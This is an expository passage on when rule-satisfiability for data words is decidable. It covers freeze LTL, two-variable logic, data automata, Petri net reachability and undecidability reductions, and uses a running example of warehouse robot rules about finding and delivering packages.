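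The formulas in their proof look like ordinary warehouse rules. They describe a computation of an incrementing counter automaton, using one kind of package for each counter. Finding a package represents an increment, delivering one a decrement, and reporting that no packages of that kind are pending a zero test. For each kind, the formulas state Rules B and D, and plain LTL describes the order of the instructions. A faulty decrement corresponds to delivering a package that the robot never found. Rule C would forbid these deliveries, and adding it makes the problem undecidable.

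A tool that implements this search always halts in principle, but nobody can give a useful time limit in advance. If the tool finds a run, the rules are satisfiable. If someone stops it before it finds one, the rules may or may not be satisfiable. The bound applies to the worst case, and a particular set of rules may be easy, as the seven combinations above show. Rule designers can help by limiting the number of package kinds that have their own reports.

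### Data automata

Rule C requires two-variable logic. Bojańczyk, David, Muscholl, Schwentick and Segoufin test satisfiability for this logic by translating formulas into data automata, which the previous section introduced.

In a data automaton, one automaton first marks the events of a run, and another then checks each package's marks separately. According to Kara and colleagues, data automata can express everything that nondeterministic register automata can, and more.

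Guha and Rishal (2026), in *Set Automata and Limits of Decidability of Two-Variable Logic on Data Words*, give an example that amounts to Rules A, B and C together. Every package must have exactly two events, a find followed by a delivery. The marks can simply be the labels, and the second automaton has three states:

| State of one package | On find | On deliver | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | go to "found" | reject | no |
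| found | reject | go to "finished" | no |
| finished | reject | reject | yes |

Site rules about the order of labels, such as the rounds of "find, find, deliver", go into the first stage.

The emptiness test works as if one copy of the second automaton ran for each package. Copies in the same state are interchangeable, so the test only counts how many are in each state. Each event advances one copy, subtracting one from the counter for its old state and adding one to the counter for its new state. A find can also start a new copy. Finished packages need no counter because they have no further events. The run succeeds if the first stage accepts and the counter for "found" is 0 at the end.

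On the six-event example this counter also takes the values 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, but it works differently from the counter in the previous procedure. Each delivery must subtract 1 and is impossible when the counter is 0, since Rule C allows only packages that the robot has found. The automaton can test the counter for zero only at the end. Emptiness is decidable if the counters lack either exact subtraction or zero tests during the run, but a machine with two counters that have both can carry out any computation.

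### Petri net reachability

A system of counters like this is a vector addition system with states (VASS), a finite-state system whose transitions add fixed lists of integers to the counters, which may never become negative (Leroux and Schmitz, 2019, *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension*). It is equivalent to a Petri net, a standard model of concurrent processes. The reachability problem is to decide whether the system can get from one given state and list of counter values to another. For the data automaton, the target is an accepting state with all counters at 0.

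Demri and Lazić cite translations in both directions between two-variable formulas and Petri nets. Translating formulas to Petri nets takes doubly exponential time, and the reverse takes polynomial time. *μ-calculus on data words* (2014) notes that emptiness for data automata is also equivalent to VASS reachability when runs are infinite, so it remains decidable. A test based on data automata can therefore show that the "find, find, deliver" rules contradict each other in shifts that end but can be satisfied together in shifts that go on forever.

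Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that reachability is decidable, but its exact complexity remained unknown until 2021. Richard Lipton had shown in 1976 that the problem needs at least exponential memory. Leroux and Schmitz gave the first upper bound in 2015, which was far above the Ackermann function. In 2019 they lowered it to the Ackermann level by analysing a version of Mayr's algorithm, which repeatedly breaks a system into simpler ones. They also showed that the problem is primitive recursive for any fixed number of counters. In 2021, Czerwiński and Orlikowski and, independently, Leroux proved a matching lower bound, so reachability is Ackermann-complete.

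Kara and colleagues had noted that satisfiability for two-variable logic has an elementary algorithm (one that runs within a fixed tower of exponentials) if and only if Petri net reachability has one. The lower bound for reachability shows that neither does. A doubly exponential translation does not affect Ackermann-completeness, so satisfiability for two-variable logic is Ackermann-complete too. Like the one-register problem, it is decidable but not primitive recursive.

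The proof by Czerwiński and Orlikowski replaces zero tests during the run with a check at the end. Suppose a counter c never exceeds M, and a second counter always holds M − c. To test whether c is 0, the system moves units from the second counter to c and then back, subtracting 1 from a third counter for each move. It can make at most M moves in each direction, and it can make all 2M only if c was 0. For M = 3, it can make 3 + 3 = 6 moves if c was 0, but only 2 + 3 = 5 if c was 1.

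The budget starts with 2M units for every planned test, so it can reach 0 at the end only if the system passed every test. The hard part is creating such a budget for an enormous M. Czerwiński and Orlikowski do this in stages and reach M = Fₖ(n) with 6k counters. In the warehouse, requiring that nothing be pending at the end of the shift can enforce many earlier checks that a particular kind of package had run out, as long as the number of packages is bounded.

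### Small numbers of counters

A designer can often avoid the worst case, which requires many counters. In a hand-written data automaton, the number of counters depends on how many stages a package can be in before it is finished. Rules A, B and C need one counter, and a packing step between finding and delivery would add a second. Every event changes these counters by at most 1. Czerwiński and Orlikowski report that reachability with one or two counters and numbers written in unary notation, which suits such small steps, is NL-complete and therefore solvable in polynomial time. An automatic translation from a two-variable formula may produce far more counters than a hand-written automaton needs.

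Research in 2026 has improved the bounds for small systems. Much of it concerns vector addition systems without states, which need three extra counters to simulate states. Chen, Fu and Zheng (2026), in *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability*, gave a PSPACE algorithm for four counters and the first elementary bound for five. In October, Chen, Fu and Fu (2026), in *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete*, showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for five counters. They proved that any reachable target can be reached by a run whose length is polynomial in the system's size when its numbers are written in unary, so a tool could stop searching at that length. They also cite a recent exponential-space bound for systems with states and three counters.

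Satisfiability is also easier to test when part of the logic is left out. The two-variable formulas for Rules A, B and C do not use "+ 1". *Extending Büchi Automata with Constraints on Data Values* (2010) notes that satisfiability without "+ 1" is NEXPTIME-complete, so a program can guess a solution and check it in exponential time. If the logic keeps "+ 1" but leaves out "<", a program can guess and check a solution in doubly exponential time, according to *Feasible Automata for Two-Variable Logic with Successor on Data Words* (2011). The site's rounds can be described with "+ 1", but Rule A needs "<" to put the delivery after the find.

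### Adding the "depot empty" report

Neither two-variable logic nor forward-looking freeze LTL with one register can express both Rule C and Rule D, the rule for "depot empty" reports. Guha and Rishal extend two-variable logic to express Rules A to D, and satisfiability remains decidable over finite runs.

Their extension adds conditions on the labels between two events of the same package. The main part of Rule D becomes

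∀x∀y(find(x) ∧ deliver(y) ∧ x < y ∧ x ~ y → no report lies between x and y)

If Rules A and B also hold, this covers all of Rule D, because every package then has a later delivery and no package has two.

Guha and Rishal test satisfiability with automata that keep identifiers in a fixed number of sets. An automaton for Rules A to D can put each found package in a set of pending packages and move it to another set on delivery. At every report, it moves whatever is still pending into a set for violations, which must be empty at the end. When only the sizes of the sets matter, counters can replace them, and emptying a set then requires a zero test.

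These zero tests are less general than those of an ordinary counter machine because the counters have a fixed order and each test checks that all counters up to a certain place are 0. Klaus Reinhardt proved that emptiness is decidable for such machines. Satisfiability therefore stays decidable if a warehouse has one report for "no small parcels pending" and another for "nothing pending at all", because the second covers everything the first does. Separate reports for small and large parcels, with neither covering the other, would make satisfiability undecidable. Guha and Rishal identify exactly which families of conditions keep it decidable.

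*Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* (Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota, 2025) proves an Ackermann upper bound on reachability for machines with ordered tests of this kind. Reachability for Petri nets is already in this complexity class, so adding the ordered zero tests that handle the report does not raise it.

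## Where satisfiability becomes undecidable

Satisfiability becomes undecidable when there are separate "depot empty" reports for small and large packages, because ordinary rules about such a warehouse can then describe the run of any computer program. Demri and Lazić prove this using the two-counter machines from Marvin Minsky's 1967 book on computation. These machines can carry out any computation, so no general method can determine whether a two-counter program ever stops.

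### A warehouse that runs a program

The rules represent a counter program in the same way as in the proof for one register. Each kind of package is a counter. Finding a package of that kind adds 1, delivering one subtracts 1, and a "depot empty" report for that kind tests for 0.

The following program uses one counter for small packages and another for large ones. It finds two small packages, then repeatedly swaps two small packages for one large one, and finally clears the large ones. Where a line number has two rows, if the counter is 0 the program reports, and otherwise it delivers.

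| Line | Event | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find small | 2 |
| 2 | find small | 3 |
| 3 | report small | 6 |
| 3 | deliver small | 4 |
| 4 | report small | 4 |
| 4 | deliver small | 5 |
| 5 | find large | 3 |
| 6 | report large | stop |
| 6 | deliver large | 6 |

Each of the nine rows becomes one label, so a label records the line number, the event and the next line. Plain LTL can then describe the order of the instructions. Let at₃ hold at every event from line 3 and to₃ at every event whose next line is 3, and so on. The program rules are

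at₁ ∧ G(to₂ → X at₂) ∧ … ∧ G(to₆ → X at₆) ∧ G(to_stop → ¬X true)

X is false at the last event of a finite run, so the last event must be one that leads to "stop".

These formulas don't yet connect the events to the counters. For example, they allow a report at line 3 while small packages are pending. Rules B, C and D, stated separately for small and large packages, provide the connection. The program's run then looks like this:

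| Line | Event | Small counter | Large counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find s1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | find s2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | deliver s1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | deliver s2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | find l1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | report small | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | deliver l1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | report large | 0 | 0 |

We can see from the small packages that the rules force an exact copy. Under Rules B and C, each delivery has its own earlier find, so the number of finds minus the number of deliveries is always the number of pending packages. The robot can therefore deliver only when the counter is at least 1, and by Rule D it can report only when the counter is 0.

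Conversely, if a program stops, its computation gives a run that meets all the rules. Each find gets a new identifier, and each delivery takes any pending package of the right kind. The rules are therefore satisfiable exactly when the program stops, so a general test for satisfiability would solve the halting problem. Rule A isn't needed, because a program may stop with packages still pending.

### Leaving out one rule

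Suppose the robot finds only one small package at the start, so line 1 leads directly to line 3. The program delivers this package there. It has no second small package to deliver, so it then reports at line 4 forever, and no finite run meets all the rules.

Without Rule C, however, the following run is allowed:

find s1, deliver s1, deliver s9, find l1, report small, deliver l1, report large

The robot never found s9, so delivering s9 is a faulty decrement, which leaves the counter at 0. The run meets Rules B and D and follows the program to "stop", so the rules are satisfiable even though the real program runs forever. Without Rule C, the rules describe only an incrementing counter automaton, whose emptiness problem is decidable on finite runs.

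Leaving out Rule B or Rule D also makes the problem decidable:

| Rule left out | What the copy gets wrong | Why satisfiability is decidable on finite runs |
|---|---|---|
| B | One delivery can clear several finds | Plain LTL can state the rest |
| C | The robot can deliver packages it never found | Forward-looking freeze LTL with one register can state the rest |
| D | The robot can report at any time | Two-variable logic can state the rest |

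Rule B is needed because giving several packages the same name never breaks Rules C and D. If a run meets Rules C and D and the program rules, so does the same run with a single identifier throughout. Without Rule B, the identifiers therefore no longer matter, leaving only an LTL formula about labels.

Each of the three rules is reasonable for a warehouse, and the problem is decidable with any two of them. A designer who wants to keep a general test can therefore weaken any one of the three. For example, Guha and Rishal showed that a single report covering both kinds of package is enough to make the problem decidable.

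Even with only one kind of report, decidability depends on the exact condition. Guha and Rishal's extension of two-variable logic stays decidable with the condition that *no* report lies between two events of the same package, but becomes undecidable with the condition that *exactly one* does.

### Why two-variable logic cannot express Rule D

The reduction also proves the earlier statement that no two-variable formula expresses Rule D. Two-variable formulas can express everything else in the reduction. Such formulas exist for Rules B and C, and the program rules need only labels and "+ 1".

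Suppose two-variable logic also had a formula for Rule D. Writing that formula once for small packages and once for large ones, then adding the other rules, would give a two-variable formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given program stops. Bojańczyk and colleagues proved that satisfiability for two-variable logic is decidable, so their procedure would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so two-variable logic has no formula for Rule D.

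Data automata cannot check Rule D either, by the same argument. They can check Rules B and C, two of them can be combined into one that checks both conditions, and their emptiness problem is decidable.

This is the mirror image of Figueira's argument that forward-looking freeze LTL with one register cannot express Rule C.

### Using two registers

A second register also makes the problem undecidable, even without past operators. For this case, Demri and Lazić represent counters differently, with values that work like numbered tickets in a shop queue. Before every instruction, the record lists two tickets for each counter, the last one issued and the last one served. The counter's value is the number of tickets issued after the last one served.

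| Instruction | Last issued | Last served | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | t0 | t0 | 0 |
| add 1 | t1 | t0 | 1 |
| add 1 | t2 | t0 | 2 |
| subtract 1 | t2 | t1 | 1 |
| subtract 1 | t2 | t2 | 0 |

Adding 1 issues a ticket with a new identifier, and a zero test checks that the last ticket issued is also the last served. Subtracting 1 must move "last served" to the ticket issued right after it. The identifiers have no order of their own, so the formula must encode which ticket came after which.

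It does this with two registers. Whenever a new ticket is issued, register 1 holds the previous ticket, and the formula stores the new one in register 2. It then requires that whenever the program subtracts 1 and the ticket in register 1 is the most recently served, the ticket in register 2 is served next. Each ticket is issued before it is served, so the formula doesn't need to look back. Like Rule E, it requires two sequences of events to go through the same identifiers in the same order.

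A deterministic two-way automaton needs only one register and no branching to check Rules B, C and D one event at a time. At a find, it stores the package in its register, scans right for a second find of that package or a report that comes before its delivery, and then returns to the find. At a delivery, it scans left for the package's find and any earlier delivery of it.

### Degrees of undecidability

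Undecidable problems differ in how much of them a program can still solve. The table summarises Demri and Lazić's results on whether any run satisfies a given formula or is accepted by a given automaton.

| Formalism | Finite runs | Never-ending runs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze LTL, one register, future operators only | decidable, not primitive recursive | only "no" can be confirmed |
| Freeze LTL, one register, future and past operators | only "yes" can be confirmed | neither can be confirmed |
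| Freeze LTL, two or more registers | only "yes" can be confirmed | neither can be confirmed |
| One-way deterministic or nondeterministic automata, any number of registers | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One-way universal or alternating automata, one register | decidable, not primitive recursive | only "no" can be confirmed |
| One-way universal or alternating automata, two or more registers | only "yes" can be confirmed | neither can be confirmed |
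| Two-way universal or alternating automata, one or more registers | only "yes" can be confirmed | neither can be confirmed |
| Two-way deterministic or nondeterministic automata, one or more registers | only "yes" can be confirmed | Σ⁰₂ at most |

The results for freeze LTL hold whether the formulas use "until" or only X and F. The result in the second row holds even if F⁻¹ is the only past operator.

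"Only 'yes' can be confirmed" means that the problem is Σ⁰₁-complete, so it is as hard as the halting problem. A search through longer and longer runs eventually confirms every "yes" answer.

"Only 'no' can be confirmed" means Π⁰₁-complete, which is as hard as showing that a program runs forever. Here a tool can eventually prove any contradictory set of rules contradictory, but it cannot confirm every satisfiable set. It can still look for runs that repeat the same pattern forever. However, some satisfiable sets must have no run with a finite description that a program could check. Otherwise, searching through such descriptions would confirm every satisfiable set and make the problem decidable.

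"Neither" means Σ¹₁-complete. A typical Σ¹₁-complete problem is whether a counter machine that may choose between instructions has a run that returns to a given line infinitely often. A program could not solve such a problem even with an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. An oracle for the halting of programs that have oracles would not be enough either, however many times one repeats this step.

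The last entry, Σ⁰₂, is far below that level. A program with an ordinary halting oracle could confirm every "yes".

Each row for universal automata also gives a result for nondeterministic ones, because a universal automaton accepts nothing exactly when its nondeterministic counterpart accepts everything. It is therefore undecidable whether a one-way nondeterministic automaton with two registers accepts every data word, which limits what one can check about a controller.

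### Why never-ending runs are harder

Satisfiability with one register and future operators is decidable on finite runs because the counter machine can make counting errors. It becomes undecidable on infinite runs because the rules can force the machine to work without errors for as long as needed.

Demri and Lazić show this by adapting a construction by Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell. Take any two-counter program P. They build a second program Q, with five counters, that simulates P over and over within a budget:

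1. At the start of a pass, the budget is D units.
2. Q simulates P from the beginning. Each step of P uses one unit, and each addition to P's counters uses another, which the matching subtraction gives back. If P stops, so does Q.
3. When the budget runs out, Q ends the simulation, collects all the used units except one, and simulates P again with this smaller budget.
4. When nothing is left to start another simulation with, the pass is complete. Q increases D by 1 and begins the next pass.

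Errors can add units but never remove them, so the budget falls by at most 1 from one simulation to the next, and by exactly 1 only if no error added a unit.

Now suppose that Q completes a pass that began with D units. For every k from 1 to D, some simulation was the last to begin with k units. The next one must have begun with k − 1, since a higher budget would have had to return to k on its way down. So the last simulation with k units was free of errors. For D = 3, for example, an error in the second simulation might make the budgets 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 1, but the last three simulations are all correct.

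A completed pass thus includes a correct simulation of P for every budget up to D. If Q completes infinitely many passes, D grows without limit, so P never stops. If P never stops, Q can complete every pass without errors. So Q has a run with infinitely many completed passes exactly when P runs forever, and no program can confirm this for every P that runs forever.

In the warehouse, Q needs five kinds of package, Rules B and D for each kind, and a rule G F pass, where "pass" marks the end of a pass. A finite run contains only finitely many passes, so it shows only that P runs for a certain time.

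Two-variable logic does not have this problem, since its satisfiability remains decidable on never-ending runs.

### Third variables, ordered identifiers and addresses

Bojańczyk and colleagues show that two-variable logic also becomes undecidable with any one of three additions: a third variable, an order on identifiers, or a second identifier per event. Their proofs use Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether one can place some of the pairs side by side, with repeats allowed, so that the first words and the second words spell the same text. For example, the pairs (a, ab) and (bc, c) have the solution "abc", since a + bc = ab + c.

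A data word can represent such a solution by listing the upper and then the lower letters of each pair. An identifier links each upper letter to its partner below:

| Pair | Upper letters | Lower letters |
|---|---|---|
| (a, ab) | a with t1 | a with t1, b with t2 |
| (bc, c) | b with t2, c with t3 | c with t3 |

Two-variable logic can require every identifier to occur exactly once in the upper text and once in the lower text, with the same letter both times. The two texts then contain the same letters equally often, but not necessarily in the same order. Each addition to the logic makes it possible to require the same order as well.

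With a third variable, a formula can express that whenever two upper letters are consecutive, their partners below are also consecutive. This works even if the formulas can use "+ 1" but not "<".

If identifiers have an order, two variables are enough to make satisfiability undecidable. The formula requires the identifiers to increase from left to right in both the upper and lower texts, so both texts list them in the same order. For a warehouse, two-variable logic is therefore undecidable if its formulas can compare due dates. However, Figueira proved that satisfiability for forward-looking freeze LTL with one register remains decidable on finite runs when formulas can compare ordered identifiers.

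With two identifiers per event, as in Rule F, the events can form a chain. Calling them packages and addresses, the upper letters carry

(p1, a1), (p1, a2), (p2, a2), (p2, a3), (p3, a3)

Each letter shares its package with one neighbour and its address with the other, which fixes the order of the whole text. The lower letters form a chain of the same package-address pairs. *Two-Variable Logic with Two Order Relations* (2011) cites a related result that, on structures that need not be sequences, finite satisfiability for two-variable logic is NEXPTIME-complete with one equality relation and undecidable with three. On data words, the problem is already undecidable with two equality relations.

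Rule E also requires the same order in two places, the finds and the deliveries. Under Rules A, B, C and E, the pending packages form a queue, where a find adds a package at the back and a delivery removes the one at the front. If there are several kinds of package, the queue can store text, with one kind for each letter. A program with one such queue can carry out any computation, so these four rules together with program rules are undecidable even if the robot never makes a report. Rules A, B and C without Rule E are decidable.

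### Identifiers that are strings

Warehouse codes often have an internal structure. A shelf code might begin with the aisle and end with the level, so a rule may need to compare the beginnings or ends of two codes. In *Undecidability of Reachability for Constraint Automata on Words* (October 2026), Michaliszyn determined which of these comparisons keep the emptiness problem decidable. The automata in the paper have registers that hold strings of 0s and 1s, and each transition can replace the strings, subject to conditions that compare the old and new ones.

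Emptiness is PSPACE-complete on finite and infinite runs if each condition states that two strings are equal or different, that one is or is not a prefix or suffix of another, or that one occurs somewhere inside another. This holds for any number of registers, even if the conditions mention particular strings. The proof splits each register into two strings of equal length, one for the prefix conditions and one, written backwards, for the suffix conditions, and then shows how to combine all these pairs into actual strings.

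The problem becomes undecidable when the automaton can also test that neither of two strings occurs inside the other. Eight registers are enough to make it undecidable, even if the conditions mention no particular string. In an earlier conference paper, Michaliszyn, Jan Otop and Piotr Wieczorek had claimed a PSPACE bound that included this test, but they later found an error in the argument.

The proof again simulates a two-counter program, with a pair of strings for each counter. In every pair, neither string occurs inside the other. A step leads from a pair (a, b) to a pair (c, d) if

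- c begins with a and ends with b,
- d ends with a, and
- neither of b and d occurs inside the other.

For example, one step leads from (0, 1) to (01, 00), and another leads from there to (0100, 0101). A pair's value is the number of steps to it from a fixed starting pair, called the anchor. The lengths of the strings cannot serve as the value because steps may add different amounts to them. A different step from (01, 00) leads to (0100, 101), which has the same value as (0100, 0101) but a shorter second string. Michaliszyn's main lemma shows that all paths between the same two pairs have the same number of steps, so the value is well defined.

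To add 1, the automaton moves the counter's pair one step forward, and to test for 0, it compares the pair with the anchor. Subtracting 1 is harder because some pairs that lead to the current one may be unreachable from the anchor. The automaton therefore starts a search pair at the anchor and moves it forward until its next step would reach the counter's pair. The search pair then becomes the counter's new value. The anchor, the two counters and the search pair take up the eight registers.

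AI models, mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-6, proposed the step relation in this proof and the way of combining strings in the PSPACE proof. Michaliszyn then simplified the arguments considerably.

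## Restricted rule languages that remain decidable

No general satisfiability test exists for forward-looking one-register formulas on infinite runs, or for Rules B, C and D with separate reports for small and large packages. Each restriction below makes a test possible but gives up something different, so the right choice depends on which rules the designer can do without.

### Safety rules

A rule is a safety rule if every violation is definite after finitely many events, whatever the robot does later. Rule B is an example, since a robot cannot undo a second find. *Safety Alternating Automata on Data Words* (Lazić, 2008) studies freeze formulas whose form guarantees that they are safety rules. They have one register and look only forward, and every "until" and every F stands under an odd number of negations. These formulas can forbid an event however far in the future it might occur, but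 can require one only by a deadline.

Pushing the negations inward turns "until" into its dual, "release". The formula φ R ψ holds if ψ holds up to and including the first event where φ holds, or forever if there is no such event. Rule D becomes

G(find → ↓((deliver ∧ ↑) R ¬report))

Rules B and D are therefore in the fragment. Every violation of Rule C can also be detected immediately, but no forward-looking one-register formula can express it. The known formulas for Rules E and F need two registers. Adding past operators or a second register to the fragment makes it undecidable again.

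Rule A is not a safety rule on never-ending runs, where a missing delivery may still come. Lazić shows that satisfiability remains decidable for combinations of safety rules with "and", "or" and "not", but no such combination expresses Rule A either. Suppose a combination of m safety rules did:

1. Let the robot find p1 over and over forever. This run breaks Rule A. After some point, all the safety rules that it breaks have visibly been broken.
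2. From that point on, let the robot deliver p1 over and over instead. The new run meets Rule A, so the combination must change its verdict, which is possible only if the run breaks at least one more of the m rules.
3. Once that violation has shown, switch back to finding p1 forever. The verdict must change again, which costs another rule.

After m + 1 switches there are no rules left to break, which is a contradiction.

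A deadline turns Rule A into a safety rule. Let δ stand for deliver ∧ ↑. The formula G(find → ↓(Xδ ∨ XXδ ∨ … ∨ Xⁿδ)) requires each found package to be delivered within the next n events, so at most n packages are ever pending.

Satisfiability for the fragment on infinite runs is EXPSPACE-complete, so a program can decide it with exponential memory. Lazić again replaces identifiers with counters that may increase by mistake. Because the rules never require an event without a deadline, the counter machine only has to run forever. Lazić proves that it can do so if it can take a certain number of steps, which is doubly exponential in the size of the automaton and can be computed. A program can guess these steps one at a time, storing only the current counter values, which fit in exponential memory.

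The restriction does not help with shifts that end, since satisfiability on finite runs is still not primitive recursive. On such runs, F φ is equivalent to φ R (φ ∨ X true), because X true is false at the last event and φ must hold by then.

Testing whether one safety rule implies another is also decidable but not primitive recursive. The test involves the negation of a safety rule, which is usually not a safety rule itself. Checking whether a new rule is redundant can therefore take far longer than checking for a contradiction.

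### Identifiers that return

Rule A only requires that an identifier return later in a delivery. Demri, D'Souza and Gascon proposed a logic of repeating values for such statements. Demri, Figueira and Praveen extended it and determined its complexity in *Reasoning about Data Repetitions with Counter Systems* (2016). Each event has a fixed list of fields, each holding a value. The formula x ≈ ⟨φ?⟩y means that the current value of x occurs in field y at some later event where φ holds. Formulas can also compare fields a fixed number of events apart and use all LTL operators, including those for the past.

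With a single field x for the package, Rule A is

G(find → x ≈ ⟨deliver?⟩x)

and Rule B is

G(find → ¬(x ≈ ⟨find?⟩x)) ∧ G(deliver → ¬(x ≈ ⟨deliver?⟩x))

Satisfiability is 2EXPSPACE-complete, so deciding it takes doubly exponential memory, which is still far below the Ackermann function. The result covers Rule A on both finite and infinite runs. The test takes less memory than the one for freeze LTL because the logic has no equivalent of Rule D, so its counters need no zero tests during the run. It also has no equivalent of Rule C, so extra deliveries do no harm and the counts need not be exact. The number of counters can be exponential in the number of fields, and Demri and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable.

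The original logic has no condition φ on the later event, and its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete for any fixed number of fields. Adding such conditions makes the problem 2EXPSPACE-complete, even for one field. Rules A and B can still be expressed without conditions if the log records found and delivered packages in two separate fields, with a dummy value in whichever field does not apply. Rule A then means that every value in the "found" field appears later in the "delivered" field.

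Rule C needs a statement about the past, G(deliver → x ≈ ⟨find?⟩⁻¹x). Demri and colleagues show that adding such statements makes satisfiability at least as hard as Petri net reachability, and therefore not primitive recursive.

If Rules A and B hold, Rule F is equivalent to requiring that the package and address at each find return together in a delivery. Allowing statements about pairs of values returning together makes the logic undecidable, even if the statements refer only to later events.

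### Several identifiers per event

Kara and colleagues designed Basic Data LTL for events that carry several identifiers. An event may also lack an identifier, which suits the "depot empty" report. The formula C_package ψ stores the current package and evaluates ψ on the events that carry it. Within ψ, operators such as F⁼ ("at some later event with this identifier") and Y⁼ ("at the previous event with this identifier") skip all other events. The strict version of Rule C, which requires a new find before each delivery of a returned package, becomes quite short:

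G(deliver → C_package Y⁼ find)

Rules A, B and C all fit in the restricted language. Satisfiability is decidable on both finite and infinite runs, and is as hard as Petri net reachability. The proof splits each event into events that each carry one identifier, then uses data automata.

Rule F does not fit, because C stores only one value. The closest attempt requires each package to return in a delivery and each address to return in a delivery:

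G(find → (C_package F⁼ deliver ∧ C_address F⁼ deliver))

If the robot finds p1 for a1 and p2 for a2, then delivers p1 to a2 and p2 to a1, it satisfies this formula but breaks Rule F.

No other formula of Basic Data LTL expresses rule F either, because it would make Post's correspondence problem decidable. In the encoding of that problem, each letter's "package" is its own name, and its "address" is the name of the next letter in the same text. If none of the given words is empty, the next letter is a bounded number of events away, so Basic Data LTL can require this. Rule F, applied to upper and lower letters in place of finds and deliveries, would then force both texts to list their letters in the same order. Kara and colleagues likewise prove that operators that follow two stored values at once make their logic undecidable.

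A designer can often avoid the problem by treating the package and its address as a single identifier. The names "p1 for a1" and "p1 for a2" are then different, and delivering p1 to the wrong address breaks Rule C because the robot never found anything with that name. However, formulas can no longer express that both names refer to the same package, so Rule B would allow the robot to find p1 once with each address.

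Rule D also falls outside the logic. It effectively requires Rule A to hold for the record so far at every report. Kara and colleagues show that adding an operator that cuts off the record in this way makes their logic undecidable. So does adding an "until" that waits for an event with the *same* identifier, as in "no report until the robot delivers this package". The logic remains decidable with an "until" that waits for a *different* identifier, so it can require, for example, that after each find the robot deliver some other package before it next recharges.

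Rule E cannot be expressed either, since Rules A, B, C and E together with program rules are undecidable.

### Quantifying over packages

For Rule D on finite runs, the forward-looking logic with one register is still available, and Figueira extends it with two quantifiers:

- ∃future φ holds if φ holds with some identifier from the current event or a later one in the register.
- ∀past φ holds if φ holds with each identifier that has occurred so far in the register.

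Besides guessing, the corresponding automata have an instruction called "spread", which starts a new thread for every identifier that threads in a given state hold. Satisfiability stays decidable because fewer threads still mean fewer obligations, since "spread" produces no more new threads from a set than from any larger set containing it. The complexity of satisfiability remains at the level of the Ackermann function, although the known upper bound is much higher for ordered identifiers.

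If past and future are swapped, either quantifier makes the logic undecidable, because each can express what Rule C adds to a counter program. With ∃past, a formula can require that every delivered package has occurred before. With ∀future, a formula at the first event can require that every package with a delivery also has a find, and an ordinary one-register formula can rule out finds after the delivery.

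Figueira's logic can express the *violations* of Rule C, however:

∃future (¬(find ∧ ↑) U (deliver ∧ ↑))

This means the robot delivers some package before finding it. A designer with Rules A, B and D can therefore test whether they allow a run that breaks Rule C. If no such run exists, Rule C is redundant. Otherwise, the designer still cannot use the logic to test whether some run meets all four rules.

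### Limiting the number of packages

The crudest restriction is to fix the list of packages and their possible addresses. All six rules then become plain LTL, and satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. If the length of the run is also bounded, satisfiability is NP-complete, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*. The formulas can become long because Rule E needs a conjunct for every ordered pair of packages, which means 20 conjuncts for 5 packages and 249,500 for 500.

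If a test with 5 packages finds a run, the rules do not contradict each other, but the robot may still be unable to meet them with 500 packages. Suppose it must scan every package before delivering any, may recharge only when nothing is pending, and must recharge after at most ten events. Five packages take exactly ten events, so a sixth makes the rules impossible to meet.

A failed test with five packages does not prove that the rules contradict each other either. If the rules require the robot to find six different packages before its first delivery, they cannot be satisfied with five packages but may be satisfiable with six.

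A cut-off is a number N such that, if any run meets the rules, some run with at most N identifiers does. Checking runs with at most N identifiers is therefore enough to decide whether any run meets the rules, however many packages it involves.

Nondeterministic automata with k registers and no guessing have a cut-off of k + 1 identifiers. The registers hold at most k identifiers at a time, so one of the k + 1 is always free to serve as a new one. If the robot may have at most five packages pending, five registers are enough for Rules A, D and E and the strict version of Rule C, so a test with six identifiers also covers shifts with 500 packages. The method also works for Rule F, but that rule needs a second register for each package's address, which raises the cut-off to 11. It does not work for Rule B, because a run that reuses the identifier of a delivered package would break that rule.

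Cut-offs are of little practical use for other rules. Forward-looking one-register formulas on finite runs have a computable cut-off, but it exceeds every primitive recursive function of the formula's length. For Rules B, C and D with two kinds of report, no program can compute a cut-off, because satisfiability is undecidable.

### Rules with arithmetic

Rules about weights, due dates or battery levels need more than tests for equality. LTLf modulo theories replaces the propositions of LTLf with first-order formulas about numbers or other data that can compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next. Satisfiability is undecidable in general, although a search finds a satisfying run whenever one exists. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule for abandoning branches of this search that cannot lead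 to such a run.

In one example, x starts below 0 and never rises, y starts at 1 and keeps rising, and the formula requires x and y to be equal eventually. A simple search would run forever. The improved search records what the steps so far imply about the current values in a formula called the history constraint. If the values are rational numbers, this constraint is x < 0 and y > 1 after both the first and second steps. More steps therefore cannot make x and y equal, and the search can stop.

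Geatti and colleagues prove that the search always halts for four kinds of formula:

- Formulas that never compare values from different steps can limit the weight the robot carries, but cannot connect a delivery to an earlier find.
- Formulas whose only temporal operators are F and two versions of X cannot state rules that apply throughout a run of any length.
- Formulas with bounded lookback may compare values across steps, but only in ways that need a bounded amount of memory.
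- Arithmetic formulas that compare variables only with each other or with constants can use k variables as registers for k pending packages. They can also express rules such as "deliver the pending package with the earliest due date first".

None of these covers Rule A for an unlimited number of pending packages. The logic allows quantifiers only within a single step, so "for every package p, G(find p → F deliver p)" is not a formula. If the data can include sets, one variable could hold the set of pending packages, and Rule A would require this set to be empty at the end. The search could still find a run if there is one, but it is not guaranteed to detect a contradiction.

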